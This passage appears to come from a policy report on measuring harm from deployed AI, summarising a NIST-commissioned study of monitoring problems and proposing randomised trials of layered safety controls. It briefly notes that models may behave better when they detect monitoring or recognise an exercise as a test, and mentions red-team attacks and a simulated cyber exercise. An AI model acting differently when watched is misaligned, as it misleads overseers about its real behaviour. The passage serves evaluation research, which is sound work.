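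### Why harm is hard to measure after release

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes why it is difficult to measure what an AI system does once people are using it. The report, written for NIST, draws on 87 papers and three workshops in the spring of 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. It records the problems participants raised but doesn't measure how common each one is.

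Their findings suggest that a hospital, for example, would struggle to learn whether a new control set had reduced harmful advice from its AI assistant. The hospital would first need to know how much harmful advice the assistant gave before the change. Workshop participants said they lacked performance baselines and reliable reference data, and without reference data nobody can tell which answers were wrong. Doctors could check a sample of answers, but this is slow and expensive, and the logs contain patients' private information.

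The hospital might count reported incidents instead. But users often don't report problems if doing so takes effort, and participants saw few incentives for companies to report theirs. Public databases each use their own criteria, and participants thought current monitoring depends too much on what reaches the news. A single newspaper story could therefore make one year's count higher than another's.

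The assistant would also change over time. If its supplier released a new version a month after the hospital adopted the controls, the hospital couldn't easily separate the effect of the controls from that of the update. Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. It may also behave better when it detects monitoring, which would make the controls look more effective than they are.

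Manipulation and disinformation are even harder to detect, because they might affect thousands of people so slightly that no individual would have anything to report. Developers of open-weight models also can't monitor what happens when other people run and modify the models on their own machines.

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories, including compliance and large-scale impacts. In discussions of compliance, people were mostly unsure which rules to check, but for large-scale impacts they still lacked basic metrics. An organisation can therefore show that it follows a framework much more easily than it can show that the framework has done any good.

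### A study that could show a fall in harm

An easy way to start testing layered controls is to review past failures. Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest asking which layer would have stopped each documented failure. They add that published accounts can't establish what a layer would have caught. It is also easy to name the missing safeguard after learning how an accident happened.

A randomised trial would avoid this. There are too few frontier developers for one, but many organisations run agents built on frontier models, and a trial could recruit several hundred of them to adopt the same control set. It might work as follows:

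1. All the organisations install the same logging and use the same definitions of an incident and a near-miss. They then record six months of results before anything changes.
2. The researchers draw lots. Half the organisations adopt the controls now and the rest a year later, keeping their existing safeguards in the meantime.
3. Outside assessors check how fully each organisation has put the controls in place, because some will adopt them only on paper.
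4. A red team attacks every organisation with all of its safeguards running, without knowing which ones have adopted the controls.
5. After a year, the researchers compare the two groups as they were drawn, including any organisations that gave up on the controls.

Choosing the first adopters by lot removes the selection problem and means that model updates would affect both groups about equally. Using the same logging in both groups prevents better monitoring from being mistaken for more harm.

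The main obstacle to these trials is the number of organisations they would need. The table shows how many each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, if the controls halve the rate of an event. The event rates are invented.

| Event | Rate without the controls | Rate with the controls | Organisations per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The red team succeeds | 40% | 20% | About 80 |
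| A serious incident within the year | 20% | 10% | About 200 |
| A severe incident within the year | 2% | 1% | About 2,300 |
| A catastrophe within the year | 0.1% | 0.05% | About 47,000 |

A trial with 200 organisations in each group could measure the first two. It could show a fall in real but moderate harm, and even that would be better evidence than exists for any of these frameworks. The trial would be expensive, and people might fairly object that its result applies only to the exact controls tested. The same objection applies to any trial of a flexible framework like the CSF, because the researchers would have to fix a list of controls in advance and so would be testing one version of the framework.

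A frontier developer could run a smaller experiment by itself. Anthropic, for example, could repeat its simulated cyber exercise with a control set switched on in a random half of the runs. With 150 runs in each condition, it would have a good chance of detecting a fall in harmful actions from 33% to 18%. The model might recognise the exercise as a test, so the result could differ from the effect in real use.

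None of these designs can directly measure an effect on catastrophes, because catastrophes are too rare. A developer has to measure earlier events, such as how many attacks get past all the safeguards together, and use a risk model to estimate the effect on catastrophes.
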